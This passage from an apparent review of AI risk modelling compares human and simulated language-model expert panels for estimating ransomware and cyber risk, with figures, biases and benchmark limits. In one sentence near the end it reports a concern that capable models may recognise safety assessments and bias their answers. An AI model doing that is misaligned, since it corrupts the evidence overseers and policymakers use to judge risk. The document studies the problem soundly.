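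The researchers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left halfway through. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what was asked. The estimates for the harder tasks therefore come from five people, who put the probability of success at 30% to 35% with the AI systems of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a system able to solve everything in Cybench.

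Most of that spread came from a split between two discussion groups. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group ended at 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other group both ended at 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI system able to solve such puzzles would help them greatly. The second group thought the puzzles were too tidy to indicate much about real operations, which involve many connected problems. Discussion had led the members of each group to agree with one another. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have reported a narrow range and had no reason to doubt it.

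The order of the questions may also have affected the experts' estimates. They saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt pushed to raise their figure each time. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a similar exercise that combines expert judgement with tests of AI capabilities, describes its estimates as highly uncertain because the panel was small and the evidence fragmentary.

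### A panel of simulated specialists

Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists to produce the thousands of estimates in all nine models. Each role described a career, a field of expertise and a way of thinking. The instructions included the factor's value without AI and a description of the benchmark task. They then listed fixed steps for the model to follow: work out what the task demands, give a first estimate, check it for overconfidence, consider what the range would imply in practice, and settle on an answer. The modellers used a single round because a second had not improved the estimates much in early trials. A human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

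The ransomware model was used to compare the simulated panel directly with the nine human experts. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences carried through to the total, where the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the panel's.

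The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because both panels started from the same figures for a world without AI. If a step already succeeds 70% of the time, anyone who expects AI to help must give an estimate between 70% and 100%. The number of criminal groups has no such ceiling, so the panels could differ much more on it.

Some simulated answers were also inconsistent. Under the instructions, the AI system could solve all the easier tasks too, so the estimated risk should never have fallen as tasks got harder, but it sometimes did. Human experts made similar mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability.

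### Testing a simulated panel against known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) also automated the feedback rounds. Five simulated experts each read the evidence and give an estimate with reasons. Another copy of the language model acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the figures and arguments. The five then revise their estimates, and the program averages them. Lorenz and Fritz ran the procedure with two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

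Nobody knows the true values of most risk estimates, so they tested the panel on a similar task with known answers. They took published tables of AI systems' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The correlation between estimated and true values was at least 0.87 for both models on every benchmark. When they also hid the names and descriptions of the systems, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero, so the panel was using the evidence it received.

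In this test, the panel could see the scores of a dozen or so similar systems and place the missing one among them. A modeller estimating how a new virus damages the lungs has no such list of known results from similar cases. Lorenz and Fritz also found that the spread of a panel's estimates was only a partial guide to uncertainty, because it showed where disagreement was largest but not how large it was.

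Lorenz and Fritz next gave their panels the questions from three studies that had used human experts. On the pilot study's questions, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher group by 5.0. They point out that the simulated panel was closer to a human panel than the human panels were to each other. But this is an easy test to pass when the humans disagree so much, since any estimate that always lay between the two groups would be within 8.3 points of at least one of them on average. SaferAI's simulated experts, which used different language models, had instead matched the lower group.

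On the ransomware questions, the panels again agreed fairly well about probabilities but not about quantities. The table shows their median answers for the most capable level of AI. The last column is the product of the two medians.

| Panel | Groups attacking | Attempts per group per year | Attempts per year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
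| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The choice of language model alone changes the estimated number of attacks by a factor of about 19. Modellers cannot fix this with a standard correction, because Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher estimates than the humans, while SaferAI's panel, which used another model from the same company, often gave lower ones.

The third comparison used 2019 estimates of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two simulated panels differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, simulated panels' estimates were close to those of human panels when questions were near a known starting point, and diverged as questions moved further from it.

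Human experts would find it hard to match language models on time and cost. Repeating the whole ransomware elicitation cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and either run took about 11 minutes.

### Starting values for a small set of records

A language model can also supply a prior for the modeller to update with data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, discusses AutoElicit, a method by Capstick and colleagues in which a language model proposes prior distributions for a simple predictive model. A specialist can add knowledge in ordinary sentences, which the language model works into the priors. Capstick and colleagues tested the method on structured prediction tasks such as classifying patients. Jackson and colleagues caution that the variables in a model of AI risk may be much more ambiguous.

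This use is safer than relying on a simulated panel's final answer, because local records can correct a language model's bad prior just as they can correct a published figure. But if nobody can observe a variable, there are no records to correct the language model's figure.

The workshop report also cites Selby and colleagues, who found that priors from language models differ between models and are biased towards subjects that appear often in the training text. A new disease is almost by definition missing from that text.

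### Five roles, one source

Simulated experts that run on the same language model share its training, so their agreement may add little evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialist roles with five identical forecasters, the panel's estimates moved by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. In the first round of the ransomware study, two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points, and the same role played by the two models differed by 4.8. After the feedback round, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

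One question from that study shows how a shared misreading can pass for consensus. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five members instead started with 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, a possible reading of the question. The fifth member of the Claude panel read it as the humans did and answered $575,000, but saw in the feedback summary that everyone else was much lower and cut the figure to $275,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every member of both panels started within 6% of $550,000.

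A modeller can use this weakness by testing the questions on a simulated panel before the human experts see them. This costs a few dollars and may reveal an ambiguous question that would otherwise waste part of a specialist's hour. For actual estimates, Lorenz and Fritz advise measuring uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between different language models, because the final spread within one panel is too narrow. Even this may understate the uncertainty, since companies probably train their models on much of the same text.

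A simulated panel may also do well on a test because the language model has memorised the answers. Lorenz and Fritz checked this by asking each model to recall the Cybench results without any supporting evidence. The typical error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the panels had the evidence. On results published after each model's training data ended, the panels' errors were not much worse, at 5.3 and 6.7 points. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the panels' accuracy on Cybench. Lorenz and Fritz could not rule it out for the sea-level study, which was published before either model's training data ended.

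Memorisation is a more serious problem when testing a simulated panel on a past epidemic. Current models' training data includes how COVID-19 turned out, so a good forecast of deaths in 2020 would not show that the panel can predict a new epidemic. Such a panel needs calibration questions whose answers have not yet been published, as Hanea and Nane recommend for human experts.

The hardest objection to using language models is that their estimates on new questions can't be checked against known answers. Lorenz and Fritz reply that the same is true of human panels. They propose tests that any reliable estimator should pass, such as being accurate on similar questions with known answers and responding sensibly to new evidence. These tests rule out the worst estimators, but a panel that passes them can still be wrong about the new question.

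Human experts also know things nobody has written down, such as what a doctor has noticed on the ward that week. Many of the Australian COVID-19 specialists had little such experience and were interpreting published reports, which a language model could also read. A simulated panel would therefore have lost less of this knowledge there than in a hospital already full of patients.

Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that nobody had shown simulated experts to be valid, but many wanted to find out whether they are, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The report also raises a problem specific to AI risk, where the language model is estimating the danger of systems like itself. More capable models may recognise when they are taking part in a safety assessment, which may bias their answers. Policymakers may also distrust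 a figure from a simulated panel even if it is as accurate as one from human experts. The report recommends combining simulated panels with human oversight, and comparing different language models before refining the wording of instructions.

### Why the estimates age

A probabilistic model tied to a benchmark can distinguish between AI systems only if they perform differently on that benchmark. Suppose experts estimate that criminals have a 60% chance of succeeding at one step if their AI system can solve the benchmark's hardest task. The model then assigns 60% to every system that solves the task, including a far more capable one released a year later.

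Murray and colleagues therefore chose only benchmarks on which the best systems still scored well below the maximum. That margin shrinks quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% later that year. Companies may also train a system on a benchmark's tasks, so that a high score no longer indicates the broad skill the experts had in mind when they gave their estimates.

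Jackson and colleagues welcome the move towards more realistic tests, such as the simulated networks on which the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the AI system Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The critic of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that benchmark scores revealed much about the same system's potential impact. The modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and they are working on adding simulated networks and incident records.

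New benchmarks would solve only part of the problem, because the other assumptions also go out of date as defenders change their methods and criminals change their targets. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, researchers will find it harder to collect figures for a world without it, which they need to work out how much AI adds. The workshop report suggests running trials in which some volunteers have AI help and others do not.

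The best argument for simulated panels here is that they are easy to rerun. When Lorenz and Fritz added post-2018 ice measurements to the sea-level briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%, and nobody had to reconvene the glaciologists. But someone still has to find the new evidence and add it to the briefing. If the questions concern the newest AI systems, a simulated panel's estimates would also cover abilities that its own language model may lack and that its training text does not describe.

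Workshop participants generally agreed that modellers should update a risk model both on fixed dates and when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or evidence that an assumption has failed. To notice a failed assumption, modellers need a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for each assumption and how confident they were in it.
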